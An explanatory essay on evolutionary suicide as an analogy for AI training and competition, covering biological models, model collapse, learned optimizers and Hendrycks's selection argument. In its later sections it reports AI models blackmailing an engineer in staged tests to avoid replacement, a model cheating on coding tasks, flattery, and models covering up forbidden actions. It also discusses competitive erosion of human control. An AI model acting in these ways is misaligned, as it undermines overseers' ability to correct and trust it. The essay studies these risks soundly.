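# Evolutionary suicide as an analogy for AI optimizers: uses and limits

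## What is evolutionary suicide, and what does it show about optimization without foresight?

Evolutionary suicide occurs when a viable population adapts, through selection among its members, until it can no longer persist. It requires no outside change, such as a drought or a new predator. Mathematical biologists have described it since the 1990s. The idea conflicts with an older confidence in natural selection. Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, trace that confidence to Darwin, who wrote in 1859 that selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself".

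Writers on artificial intelligence use evolutionary suicide as an analogy because natural selection is a well-studied case of optimization without foresight. Improvement comes in small steps, each kept for its immediate effect, regardless of where the steps lead. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, also proceeds by small steps, and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will select AI systems much as nature selects organisms. How far such comparisons hold depends on the details of the biological process.

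### How selection can harm the population it acts on

Natural selection increases the share of whatever leaves more copies than its current rivals. Suppose a trait gives its bearers a few more offspring than their neighbours, but each additional bearer slightly reduces the number of offspring everyone has. The trait still spreads, because the reduction affects bearers and non-bearers alike, so bearers continue to have more offspring than their neighbours.

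Selection favors height in trees because a taller tree gets more light and shades its neighbours. But as Dieckmann and Ferrière explain, growing wood takes resources that a tree could have put into seed. Once all the trees are tall, none gets more light than its neighbours, and all have less to put into seed. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a trait's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. They often compare the result to the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a pasture each gain by grazing more animals but together ruin it.

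Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, brought the idea to readers outside biology in his 2007 essay *Evolving to Extinction*, on the site Read the Sequences. One of its examples is a variant of the male sex chromosome found in some mice. A normal male passes that chromosome to about half of his young, the sons. A male with the variant has only sons, all of whom carry it, so the variant is passed on twice as often as the ordinary chromosome. Females become scarce, but this hurts all males equally, so the variant keeps its advantage until no females are left. Yudkowsky expected a single interbreeding population to go extinct this way. He says the variant stays rare in real mice, perhaps because they live in separate groups and the groups it takes over die out.

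Yudkowsky extended the lesson to humanity in that essay. People are less likely to help a stranger when other bystanders are present, and he speculated that selection had favored being the last to step forward. If humanity fails to meet a threat to its survival because everyone waits for someone else, he wrote, it too will have evolved to extinction. The human case lacks the chromosome's clear mechanism of inheritance and definite two-to-one advantage.

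### A worked example

A small calculation shows where the point of no return comes from. It is an illustration made for this text and describes no actual species. Let N be the density of a population, x the aggressiveness of one individual, and X the average aggressiveness. Each individual's growth rate, births minus deaths, is

−1 + 4N − N² − XN + kN(x − X), with k greater than zero.

The −1 means that a solitary individual fails to replace itself. The term 4N stands for the benefits of company, such as finding mates, and −N² for crowding. The term −XN is the harm that fighting does to everyone. The last term is the private advantage an individual gains by being more aggressive than average and taking something from the others.

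When all individuals are alike, the last term vanishes and the population holds steady where N² − (4 − X)N + 1 = 0. The larger of the two solutions is the stable density, and the smaller is the threshold below which the population falls to zero. Such thresholds arise where individuals need others to thrive, which ecologists call the Allee effect.

| Average aggressiveness X | Stable density | Threshold density |
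|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 2.62 | 0.38 |
| 1.9 | 1.37 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| above 2 | none | none |

At the stable density the residents' growth is zero, so a mutant's growth is kN(x − X), which is positive whenever the mutant is more aggressive than the average. Aggressiveness therefore keeps rising, which lowers the stable density and raises the threshold until the two meet at X = 2. At X = 2.1 growth is negative at every density, and the population collapses to zero. An individual with x = 2.1 does well among neighbours at 1.95, even though a population of such individuals dies out. Selection does not reverse during the collapse, because the more aggressive individuals still decline more slowly than the rest.

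Compare a population in which a solitary individual can thrive, with growth of

1 − N − XN + kN(x − X).

The more aggressive mutant again always spreads, but the stable density is now 1/(1 + X). It is a half at X = 1 and a tenth at X = 9, and it never reaches zero, because individuals meet less often as the population thins and fighting does less damage. Dieckmann and Ferrière call such a decline evolutionary deterioration and distinguish it from evolutionary suicide. Selection alone does not drive the population extinct, though chance events may do so once it has become very small.

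The same contrast explains why evolutionary suicide requires an abrupt passage to extinction. Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann found this result for populations spread over many patches of habitat (*Evolutionary suicide and evolution of dispersal in structured metapopulations*, 2002). Gyllenberg and Parvinen extended it to a wide class of models in a follow-up that was published first (*Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, 2001).

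To see why, suppose that density did fall smoothly to zero as a trait approached some limit. Close to the limit, the population would be so sparse that a mutant would have hardly any rivals to exploit. It could spread only if it could grow in an almost empty habitat, and types beyond the limit cannot. Dieckmann and Ferrière express this algebraically. Let c be the limit, with viable types above it. Near the limit, an individual of type y grows at the rate r[(y − c) − N/K], where N is the population density and r and K are positive constants. Residents of type x settle at the density N = K(x − c), so a mutant of type y among them grows at the rate r(y − x). This rate is positive only if y is greater than x, meaning that the mutant is farther from the limit than the residents are, so selection moves the population away from the limit.

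In the first aggression model, the population is still at density 1 when it reaches the limit. This is crowded enough for aggression to be advantageous, so selection pushes the population past the limit.

*Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation* (Boldin and Kisdi, 2016) reports an exception to this rule in models of disease. The models assume that each host meets the same number of others per day however few remain, which is roughly true of sexually transmitted infections and of animals that gather in herds. A shrinking population therefore doesn't lower each host's risk of infection, and the pathogen can evolve so that its hosts decline smoothly to extinction and it dies out with them. The pathogen can even cause this by becoming milder. Infected hosts then live longer and infect more of the others, so if infected hosts have few young, births no longer make up for deaths.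 The earlier proofs had assumed that a mutant's growth rate is well defined in an empty habitat, which is not true in these models.

### Extinction while a fixed quantity improves

In *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013) proved that a population can evolve to extinction even when selection steadily increases one fixed measure of fitness. Biologists had come to think such populations were safe. The result also shows that evolutionary suicide doesn't require the kind of rivalry in which aggressive individuals gain at the expense of others.

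In one of their models, a population of density N in one season has density sN²e^(−N) in the next. Here s is a heritable growth rate, the square reflects the difficulty of finding a mate when numbers are low, and the exponential factor reflects overcrowding. A mutant with a higher s outgrows the residents by the same ratio every season, however crowded the population is, so selection always raises s.

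As s increases, the population at first becomes denser. It then goes through bigger booms and deeper crashes, in regular cycles and later in chaotic ones. At s ≈ 19.63, the largest boom reaches a density of about 10.6, and the crash after it leaves about 0.054, which is exactly the threshold density at that value of s. At any higher s, the crash after a boom sooner or later takes the population below the threshold, and it dies out.

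Parvinen and Dieckmann found the same in a model of consumers that live on a shared food stock. The most efficient harvesters displace all the others and can be efficient enough to destroy the stock. The two routes to extinction also have different warning signs. A population at a steady density usually declines before it goes extinct, but a fluctuating one may show no downward trend, only a change in the size and rhythm of its swings.

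The outcome also depends on which trait evolves. Parvinen (2016), in *Evolution by natural selection to extinction*, derived a similar seasonal model from the behavior of individuals, in which egg survival and harvesting effort both affect the population's growth factor. Selection raises both traits. Higher egg survival can make the population dynamics chaotic and lead to evolutionary suicide. More harvesting only scales the population down, and it dies out by chance when few individuals remain.

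### How strong the evidence is

Evolutionary suicide is well established in models. Vitale and Kisdi, in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, credit the earliest example to Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams, who in 1994 modelled prey that forage less to avoid predators. When prey are hard to catch, more predators are searching at any moment and fewer are eating, so each remaining prey animal is in more danger and selection favours foraging even less. Births fall, and the population reaches its threshold and crashes. This happens only if the predators have other food, because the model has no such threshold when they depend entirely on the evolving prey. Dieckmann and Ferrière collect further examples, including the evolution of dispersal, the erosion of altruism by individuals that give slightly less than their neighbours, and earlier maturation in heavily fished stocks.

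Evolutionary suicide is much harder to prove in nature. Most species that ever lived are extinct, and Parvinen and Dieckmann point out that it is difficult to tell whether selection or something else killed them. They allow that evolutionary suicide may be fairly common. They also list things that can prevent it: fitness losses that grow with the trait, a population divided among separate places, and kinship between neighbors, which favors cooperation.

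The best direct evidence comes from microbes. Parvinen and Dieckmann cite 2003 experiments by Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer on *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose cells gather when starved and form spores. Some mutants, called cheaters, make few spores on their own but more than their share in mixed groups. Schaal, Manhes and Velicer (2025) report in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* that cheaters have spread quickly in repeated laboratory experiments, sometimes causing populations to crash or even go extinct.

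In a newer experiment, described in *Putting theory to the test*, Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024) grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* on gelatin, which the cells can use only after enzymes they release into the liquid have digested it. Normal cells use some of their resources to make these enzymes. A mutant strain makes none and barely grows alone, but it outgrows normal cells when the two share a vessel. The researchers pumped in fresh medium and drained off the mixture fast enough that the cells had to double every 5.8 hours to avoid being washed out.

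In two runs with only normal cells, the population settled at an optical density (a measure of cloudiness that tracks cell numbers) of about 0.30 and stayed there for the rest of the eight days of flow. Four other runs began with 10 percent non-producing mutants. In three of them, the non-producers rose to roughly 80 percent of the cells and then leveled out, and the population fell below the limit of detection. The fourth population fell to about 0.05 but survived, and its non-producers became rarer, possibly because a faster-growing cooperator had evolved.

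This is good evidence that a trait which wins within a population can destroy it. It is weaker evidence that this happens without intervention, since the researchers supplied the mutants, stirred the vessel so that cooperators could not cluster, and set the rate of loss. In the runs with only normal cells, non-producers arose on their own but reached only 3 and 5 percent by the end. Other conditions can reverse the result. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) engineered bacteria that share a compound they need to survive a lethal stress. They found that when the population is spatially divided, a collapse caused by cheaters can help cooperation recover.

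### Four tests for a parallel in AI

Anyone who claims that some development in AI resembles evolutionary suicide should be able to answer four questions.

1. What is the population? Selection needs variants that exist side by side, pass on their traits and displace one another. In the gelatin experiment these are cells. In AI they might be copies of a program, competing products or firms, and an argument that holds for one of these may fail for another.

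2. What private advantage spreads the trait? The gain has to go to the bearer, relative to its rivals, at the time when selection acts. For the mouse chromosome it is a doubled rate of transmission. That a trait is dangerous does not explain why it should become common.

3. What shared good does it wear down? The bearers must depend on this good themselves, as the mutant bacteria depend on other cells' enzymes. A weed that drives out every other plant in a field and goes on thriving has not committed evolutionary suicide, however bad the result for the other plants. Likewise, AI systems that flourished at human expense would be a disaster of a different kind.

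4. Where is the threshold? There has to be a level of the shared good below which the population cannot recover, and selection has to push toward it. If the pressure eases as the population declines, as in the second aggression model, the likely result is a poorer population that survives. If it stays constant, as in Boldin and Kisdi's herds, even a smooth decline can end at zero.

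## Can training a neural network go wrong the way evolutionary suicide does?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. To train a network, engineers define a loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the ones they want. They then use gradient descent, which repeats one step many times:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss.

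The gradient holds one number for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Subtracting the gradient moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, if a network has a single parameter w, a loss of (w − 3)² and a step size of 0.1, the gradient at w = 0 is −6. The step takes w to 0.6, and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76.

Natural selection likewise keeps small changes for their immediate effect, but gradient descent gets more information from each step, as the engineer Eric Drexler (2026) points out in *The Resource Frame*. A failed organism affects later generations only by being absent from them, whereas even a poor intermediate state of a network provides information about how to adjust its weights.

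A difference more relevant to evolutionary suicide is that training on a fixed loss has no gap between individual and collective effects. In the aggression model above, selection favors changes that benefit an individual who makes them alone, even though everyone loses when all make them. In training, the gradient is calculated from the loss of the whole network and each step updates the whole network, so the loss falls if the step is small enough.

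Ordinary training therefore fails the four tests for a parallel. It updates a single set of parameters, so there is no population of rivals. Unlike the mouse chromosome, which gains by beating its ordinary counterpart, no part of the network gains by beating another, because gradient descent adjusts each part by its effect on the loss of the whole. The training data stay the same whatever the network does, so there is no shared good to wear down. Engineers save copies during training, so they can stop a bad run and restore an earlier version.

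A training run can still destroy its own progress. In the one-parameter example, each step multiplies the distance from w = 3 by 1 − 2 × step size. With a step size of 1.1, that factor is −1.2, so w jumps back and forth across the target and lands farther away each time. This resembles the booms and crashes in Parvinen and Dieckmann's seasonal model. Training can also create this danger itself. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the loss surface under a network becomes more sharply curved as training proceeds, until the steps are just about large enough to overshoot. The resemblance ends there, because the curvature then stopped rising and hovered near that limit while the loss kept falling, though unevenly.

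### Training with feedback

Individual and collective effects can also differ when several learners train against one another. Suppose one learner controls x and has the loss 2y − x, while another controls y and has the loss 2x − y. Each can lower its own loss by raising its own number. But with a step size of 0.1, each step raises both numbers by 0.1, which raises each learner's loss by 0.1. Each gradient is correct only on the assumption that the other learner's number stays fixed.

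In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied a repeated version of this problem, using the prisoner's dilemma. In each round of that game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Independent gradient learners ended up defecting. When each learner's gradient update also accounted for how its own behavior would change the other's next update, the pair learned to cooperate by playing tit for tat.

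Such a pair passes the tests for a private advantage and a shared good. It has no threshold unless something in the setting makes the losses irreversible. In a laboratory, the person running both learners can stop them.

Feedback also arises when models learn from data that earlier models produced. The best-known experiment appears in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers further trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 115 to 34. They then trained a second model on text that the first had written, a third on the second's text, and so on. Predictions of real text got worse, and rare kinds of text disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits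 with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept 10 percent of the original text in every generation, the decline was minor.

A simple calculation, again made up for illustration, shows why keeping real data helps. A first model estimates an average from n real measurements, each with a random error of variance 1, so the variance of its estimate is 1/n. It then generates n artificial measurements scattered around that estimate, and the next model averages those. If each generation discards the older data, a fresh error joins the old ones every time, and after k generations the variance is k/n. If each generation keeps everything, the newest batch is only one part in k of the data, so its error counts for only 1/k as much. The variance is then

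(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)/n,

which never exceeds 1.645/n. After 100 generations the variance has grown a hundredfold in the first case and by a factor of about 1.63 in the second.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved the same contrast for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They also found that accumulating data prevented collapse in small language models. In *Strong Model Collapse*, however, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that even one artificial example per thousand could stop larger datasets from improving their regression models' performance. This is a weaker kind of collapse, since the model stops improving instead of steadily getting worse, but it would matter to developers who rely on more data for progress.

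In model collapse, errors accumulate by chance, much as a small population can lose traits by luck, whereas in evolutionary suicide a trait spreads because it outcompetes its rivals. The supply of training data is a closer parallel. Machine-written text is cheap to publish, but it dilutes the human writing that everyone's models depend on. The old writing survives in archives, though, so the supply can't fall as far as the grass in a grazed pasture can.

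### Two lessons from evolution

Writers on AI draw a second lesson from evolution, which they often conflate with evolutionary suicide. Selection for one thing can produce creatures that want another. Natural selection favored reproduction, for example, but it produced humans who pursue food, sex, friendship and much else, and who use contraception. This mismatch lesson differs from the extinction lesson, which is that selection can destroy the population it acts on.

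*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the standard statement of the mismatch lesson. Gradient descent searches for parameters that score well, and it may find a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Training scores this learned optimizer by its behavior on the training data, so a network whose goal differs from the training objective can score just as well if both call for the same actions there. The difference shows only when circumstances change, as it did for humans when contraception became available.

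Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the lesson central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), the book compares a trained AI's preferences to the human taste for ice cream, which would have been hard to predict from the pressures that shaped our ancestors.

Mismatched goals and extinction can occur separately. Humans have mismatched goals but remain numerous, while the bacteria that stop making enzymes and ruin their population have no goals at all. An AI whose goals differ from its makers' intentions might threaten people, but that would not mean that training had destroyed the AI.

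In the 2023 essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell measures evolution's success by how many copies of human genes exist. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. By that measure, the evolution of intelligence was a great success, regardless of what individual people want. Cannell argues that if a mismatch between what individuals want and what spreads their genes usually led to disaster, there would be ruins left by earlier species that became intelligent and then died out.

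A commenter named TekhneMakre replied with an imaginary gene that, like aggressiveness in the model above, gives its carriers an advantage over the rest but harms everyone. Selection spreads the gene even if the species then goes extinct. TekhneMakre concluded that selection promotes relative frequency within a population and that total numbers are a by-product. Cannell answered that selection also works on larger units, and pointed to the defenses organisms have evolved against DNA that copies itself at their expense. TekhneMakre responded that selection between species is far weaker than selection within them.

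Whether evolutionary suicide counts as a failure depends on the target. If the target is survival, evolutionary suicide is a failure and humanity so far is a success. If the target is relative frequency, gene A succeeds completely, and people who choose to have few children fail. No single target makes both cases failures, so anyone who cites both as proof that optimizers miss their targets has changed the target between examples.

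But Cannell's evidence is weak, because the lack of ruins fits equally well with intelligent species usually surviving and with no earlier species having reached that stage. A species-wide score also averages over billions of people, most of whom could fail to reproduce without affecting the result. A developer who puts a single powerful system in charge of something important can't rely on such an average.

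### Objections to the human comparison

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected to the mismatch lesson in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) and the discussion that followed it. He argued that evolution shaped the inborn circuits that determine what a brain finds rewarding, but each person then learns from their own experiences. Evolution could not choose those experiences or correct a reward that went to the wrong behavior, while AI developers can do both. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the automation company Mechanize, add that the genome contains nothing an organism learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network. They consider human upbringing a better comparison. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably come to condemn it too.

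One good reply is to compare evolution with AI research as a whole, and a human lifetime with a training run. Researchers, like evolution, supply the rewards and the learning rules, and the learning happens during the training run, as it does during a lifetime. A person's values can differ both from what the brain's reward circuits reinforce and from what leads to reproductive success. Similarly, a network's goals could differ from what its training rewarded, and the rewards could differ from what the researchers wanted.

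Choosing what to reward also differs from choosing what results. Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, describes breeders who picked the best layers in each coop and got aggressive birds that made their neighbors lay less. The breeders' own criterion favored hens that gained at the coop's expense, which the breeders hadn't intended. The optimist replies that a breeder who thought about the pressure being applied could have foreseen this. An experiment by the geneticist William Muir (1996) supports that reply. He selected whole families by their performance in shared cages, and yearly deaths fell from 68 percent to 8.8 percent within two generations. Muir could do this because dead hens are easy to count, whereas a flaw that didn't show during training would be much harder to select against.

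Drexler objects to a different part of the comparison. Every organism alive descends from an unbroken line of survivors, so self-preservation underlies everything else about it. AI development selects parameters, network designs and training procedures for how well they perform tasks, and an individual system's survival is not part of the score. Drexler therefore expects AI systems to act when asked and to lack a basic drive to persist. He compares them to domestic animals, and worries more about systems that please people in harmful ways. (Whether competition among finished products brings survival back in is a matter for the next section.)

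The best reply is that self-preservation can arise without selection for it. A system that pursues almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, because shutdown would prevent it from achieving the goal. Drexler accepts this reasoning for systems that act on such goals, and lists several ways such systems could arise, including reinforcement learning and imitation of the people in the training data.

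Tests of existing models support parts of both positions. When Anthropic placed its Claude 4 models in fictional situations where they could avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer, they sometimes did. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the safety training had covered too little, so the model treated the scene as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. In a related test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude. This is the imitation Drexler describes, but in such cases the model also reasoned in writing, as the reply predicts, that shutdown would prevent it from serving its assigned goal, so it had to prevent shutdown.

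Barnett and colleagues also say that the evolution analogy yields no testable predictions about current AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence, including the blackmail tests, a Claude model that cheated on coding tasks and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and flattery are human behaviors, so they count against the idea that AIs have alien drives. They add that users rarely catch AIs plotting against them. But Jack Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, has since mentioned in *Interpretability team priorities update* that AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

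The mismatch lesson predicts that good behavior learned in training will often fail to carry over to new situations, and researchers can test this now. Such failures would not show that evolution is the right comparison, because ordinary statistics also predicts poor results far from the training data. But it would count against the lesson if good behavior carried over reliably, or if researchers could predict which values a given training method produces.

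### How far designers' choices take hold

*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior Anthropic intends for Claude, and concedes that the model may not always live up to them. Kutasov and colleagues tested ways to bring the model's behavior closer to what was intended, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model took the unethical option in three kinds of staged dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

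The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1 percent. A quite different dataset, in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on it also did better in a broader audit of its behavior. The quality of the answers was crucial, since misbehavior stayed at 19 percent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

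These results partly support Pope, because the developers' choice of data strongly affected behavior in situations the data did not resemble. They also go against the simplest version of "you get what you train for". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on imitations of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The authors don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

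In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then fine-tuned both on identical examples. The models generalized differently from those examples and ended up with different values. Examples of good conduct therefore do not by themselves determine a model's values, which is the core of the mismatch lesson. In this case, though, the developers also chose the documents that caused the difference.

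The effect doesn't always last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared a model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well with one trained on the same number about AIs that behave badly. Both models then learned to reason about mathematics and code. The first model gave better answers on questions resembling the documents, but the two mostly scored alike in realistic conversations. On tasks where they acted as agents, neither differed clearly from a model trained without such documents. These results may differ from Anthropic's partly because Anthropic combined its documents with further training on good behavior, while OpenAI gave its models no safety training afterwards.

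Developers make faster progress on faults they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed methods devised by 28 experienced human researchers. Other faults are easy to miss. In an interview summarized by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans describes asking Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

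Evan Hubinger (2025), who led the 2019 paper on learned optimizers, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models seemed to him "pretty well aligned", but he remained very worried about future ones. A year later, Lindsey was more critical of the training itself, writing that it often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. This weakens the advantage Pope claimed for developers over evolution, because developers can correct only the faults they detect. Lindsey's team is now working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

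## Does competition select AI systems the way nature selects organisms?

Gradient descent improves one network at a time. But once companies sell their models, the models compete for users, and developers base new ones on the designs that did well. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that this process is natural selection and will tend to produce AI systems that work against people.

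### Hendrycks's argument

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together suffice for natural selection: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to software. AI systems vary because companies, armed forces and private users adapt them to different tasks. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and network designs. People adopt, copy and imitate some systems more than others, which is what Hendrycks means by fitness. He compares AI systems to web browsers. Google's Chrome did so well that Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer for a browser built on the same technology.

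Competition between companies and between states creates the selection pressure. A company that hands more work to AI cuts its costs, and its competitors must follow or lose business. If the system makes no visible mistakes for months, the company drops its human checks as a needless expense. Looser rules also give an agent an advantage, because one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can and can also profit from breaking the law when it won't be caught.

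Hendrycks concludes that the most successful agents will be selfish, by which he means that they behave in ways that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. This definition is broad enough to include an AI system that takes over a job and leaves the worker unemployed, even if the system has no concept of a worker, and a product that has become too awkward to switch off. The breadth makes the conclusion easier to accept, but less alarming than the word "selfish" suggests.

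His historical evidence is that AI has become harder to understand as it has improved. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could read. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and could learn other games the same way, but nobody wrote its strategy down. Developers did give up transparency for performance here, but that doesn't show that competition favors deception.

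Animals often cooperate, and Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms would protect people:

- Reciprocity works when each side can repay the other. Hendrycks expects people to have little to offer AI systems far more capable than themselves, much as ravens have little to offer people.
- Help for relatives spreads when rB > C, where r is the degree of relatedness, B the benefit to the relative and C the cost to the helper. Between people and AI systems r is close to zero. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) AI systems that share code would have reason to favor one another.
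- Selection between groups rewards cooperation within a group. But a group made up only of AI systems would beat a mixed one unless the people in it contributed something, and rivalry between groups can be vicious, as it is among chimpanzees.

The argument about reciprocity depends on how long AI systems need people. They still need people to build their chips, supply their electricity and pay for their services, and Hendrycks accepts that cooperation makes sense while that lasts.

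### Displacement or suicide?

Under the heading "Evolution Is Not for the Good of the Species", Hendrycks answers technologists who would welcome AI as humanity's successor. He argues that unchecked evolution would be bad for the AI systems too. Arms races use up resources and often leave each side no better off, and a population of altruists doesn't last, because exploiters do better within it. The result could be a world of AI systems in permanent conflict.

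This is the mechanism behind evolutionary suicide, in which individuals benefit by harming the group they belong to. But Hendrycks never mentions it or predicts that AI systems would die out. His closest example is Nazism, which spread by driving its followers into a war in which millions of Germans died.

The results of the four tests for a parallel depend on which population is considered. If it is the AI systems, they have rival variants and a private advantage but no shared good. Hendrycks expects AI to act like an invasive species and humans to become "a displaced, second-class species". This resembles the case of the weed that takes over a field and thrives. It would be suicide only if the AI systems ruined something they still needed, such as the human economy that makes their chips, and Hendrycks expects that dependence to fade.

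The parallel is closer if the population is the companies and states that adopt AI. Hendrycks imagines a war in which giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of them, but a side that holds back alone is certain to lose. Suppose the two sides are otherwise evenly matched, and the total risk is 10 percent whether one side or both go ahead.

| | Chance that side A wins | Chance that side B wins | Chance that both lose control |
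|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Only A goes ahead | 90% | 0 | 10% |
| Both go ahead | 45% | 45% | 10% |

Going ahead raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent if B holds back, and from 0 to 45 percent if B also goes ahead. The same is true for B. But if both go ahead, each has a 45 percent chance of winning, which is worse than the 50 percent each would have had if neither had gone ahead.

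The shared good here is people's ability to correct AI systems or shut them down. All the competing companies depend on it, and each weakens it by delegating more. There may also be a point of no return, once AI systems run power grids and banks and switching the systems off would do too much harm. The pressure to delegate doesn't obviously ease as control declines, since a company that is losing to faster rivals has the same reason to delegate however little control is left. In that respect the case resembles the aggression model that ends in extinction more than the one that ends in a small surviving population.

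Nobody has measured where such a point lies. It is also unclear what would die out, since companies run entirely by AI might keep trading after their owners had lost control of them. "Collective ruin" describes this better than "extinction" does, because the people in charge would all lose control and each of them would have helped cause that loss.

### What a formal model would need

The economist Tyler Cowen asked in 2023 for a formal model of the danger. Hendrycks does appeal to an equation, published by George Price in 1970, which describes how the average of any trait z changes from one generation to the next:

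change in average z = [cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] / average w.

Here w is the number of successors a system leaves, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a system and its successors. The first term, the covariance, is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term measures changes made in copying. The equation holds for any population as a matter of arithmetic, so it can't show that AI systems will become selfish without estimates of how large the two terms are.

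Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of the AI systems in use cheat on their tasks, and that each of these leaves 1.2 successors for every one left by an honest system. With exact copying, the share of cheats rises to 23.1 percent in the next generation and eventually to 100. If developers find and correct one in ten cheats each generation, the share settles at 40 percent. If they correct one in five, it falls to 18.5 percent in the next generation and keeps falling toward zero. The threshold between these outcomes is one in six. Much of the argument about AI evolution depends on whether developers can keep their correction rate above such a threshold as cheating becomes harder to detect.

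Even this model would not represent evolutionary suicide, because it tracks only shares. It would also need an equation for the resource that cheating depletes, such as users' trust.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2007 essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that although bankruptcy may remove badly run companies, companies do not copy themselves faithfully enough for improvements to build on one another. If each generation adds one unit of improvement and keeps a fraction h of the previous total, the total can never exceed 1/(1 − h). That limit is 2 units if successors keep half and 100 if they keep 99 percent.

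The objection is weak for AI systems, since computers copy files almost perfectly. The copying may even be too exact, because evolution also needs variation, and most of that will come from developers and users who alter the copies. The objection is stronger for companies, but evolutionary suicide does not require a long series of improvements. The bacteria that ruined their populations in Lynn and colleagues' experiment merely lacked an enzyme. Similarly, companies could copy a single bad practice from one another, such as skipping a safety test, without copying anything else faithfully.

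### Breeding and going wild

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that the conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, the kind that shaped lions and cuckoos.

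Boudry and Friederich regard present AI as domesticated, since people decide which models to build, release and discard. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Companies also borrow ideas from one another and redesign whole systems at once, whereas Darwinian evolution typically proceeds by small changes within separate lines of descent. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because armies could breed it for aggression, as some people breed dogs. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems went feral, copying themselves and competing without human control.

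Hendrycks partly anticipated this in an appendix. He wrote that people choosing AI systems under competitive pressure mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, and that if one developer breeds out selfish traits, another can build a fitter system that has them. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development counts as natural selection.

We can't tell from either label which traits will spread. The hen breeders described earlier and William Muir both controlled all reproduction, but the breeders got aggressive birds and Muir got peaceful ones because they measured different things.

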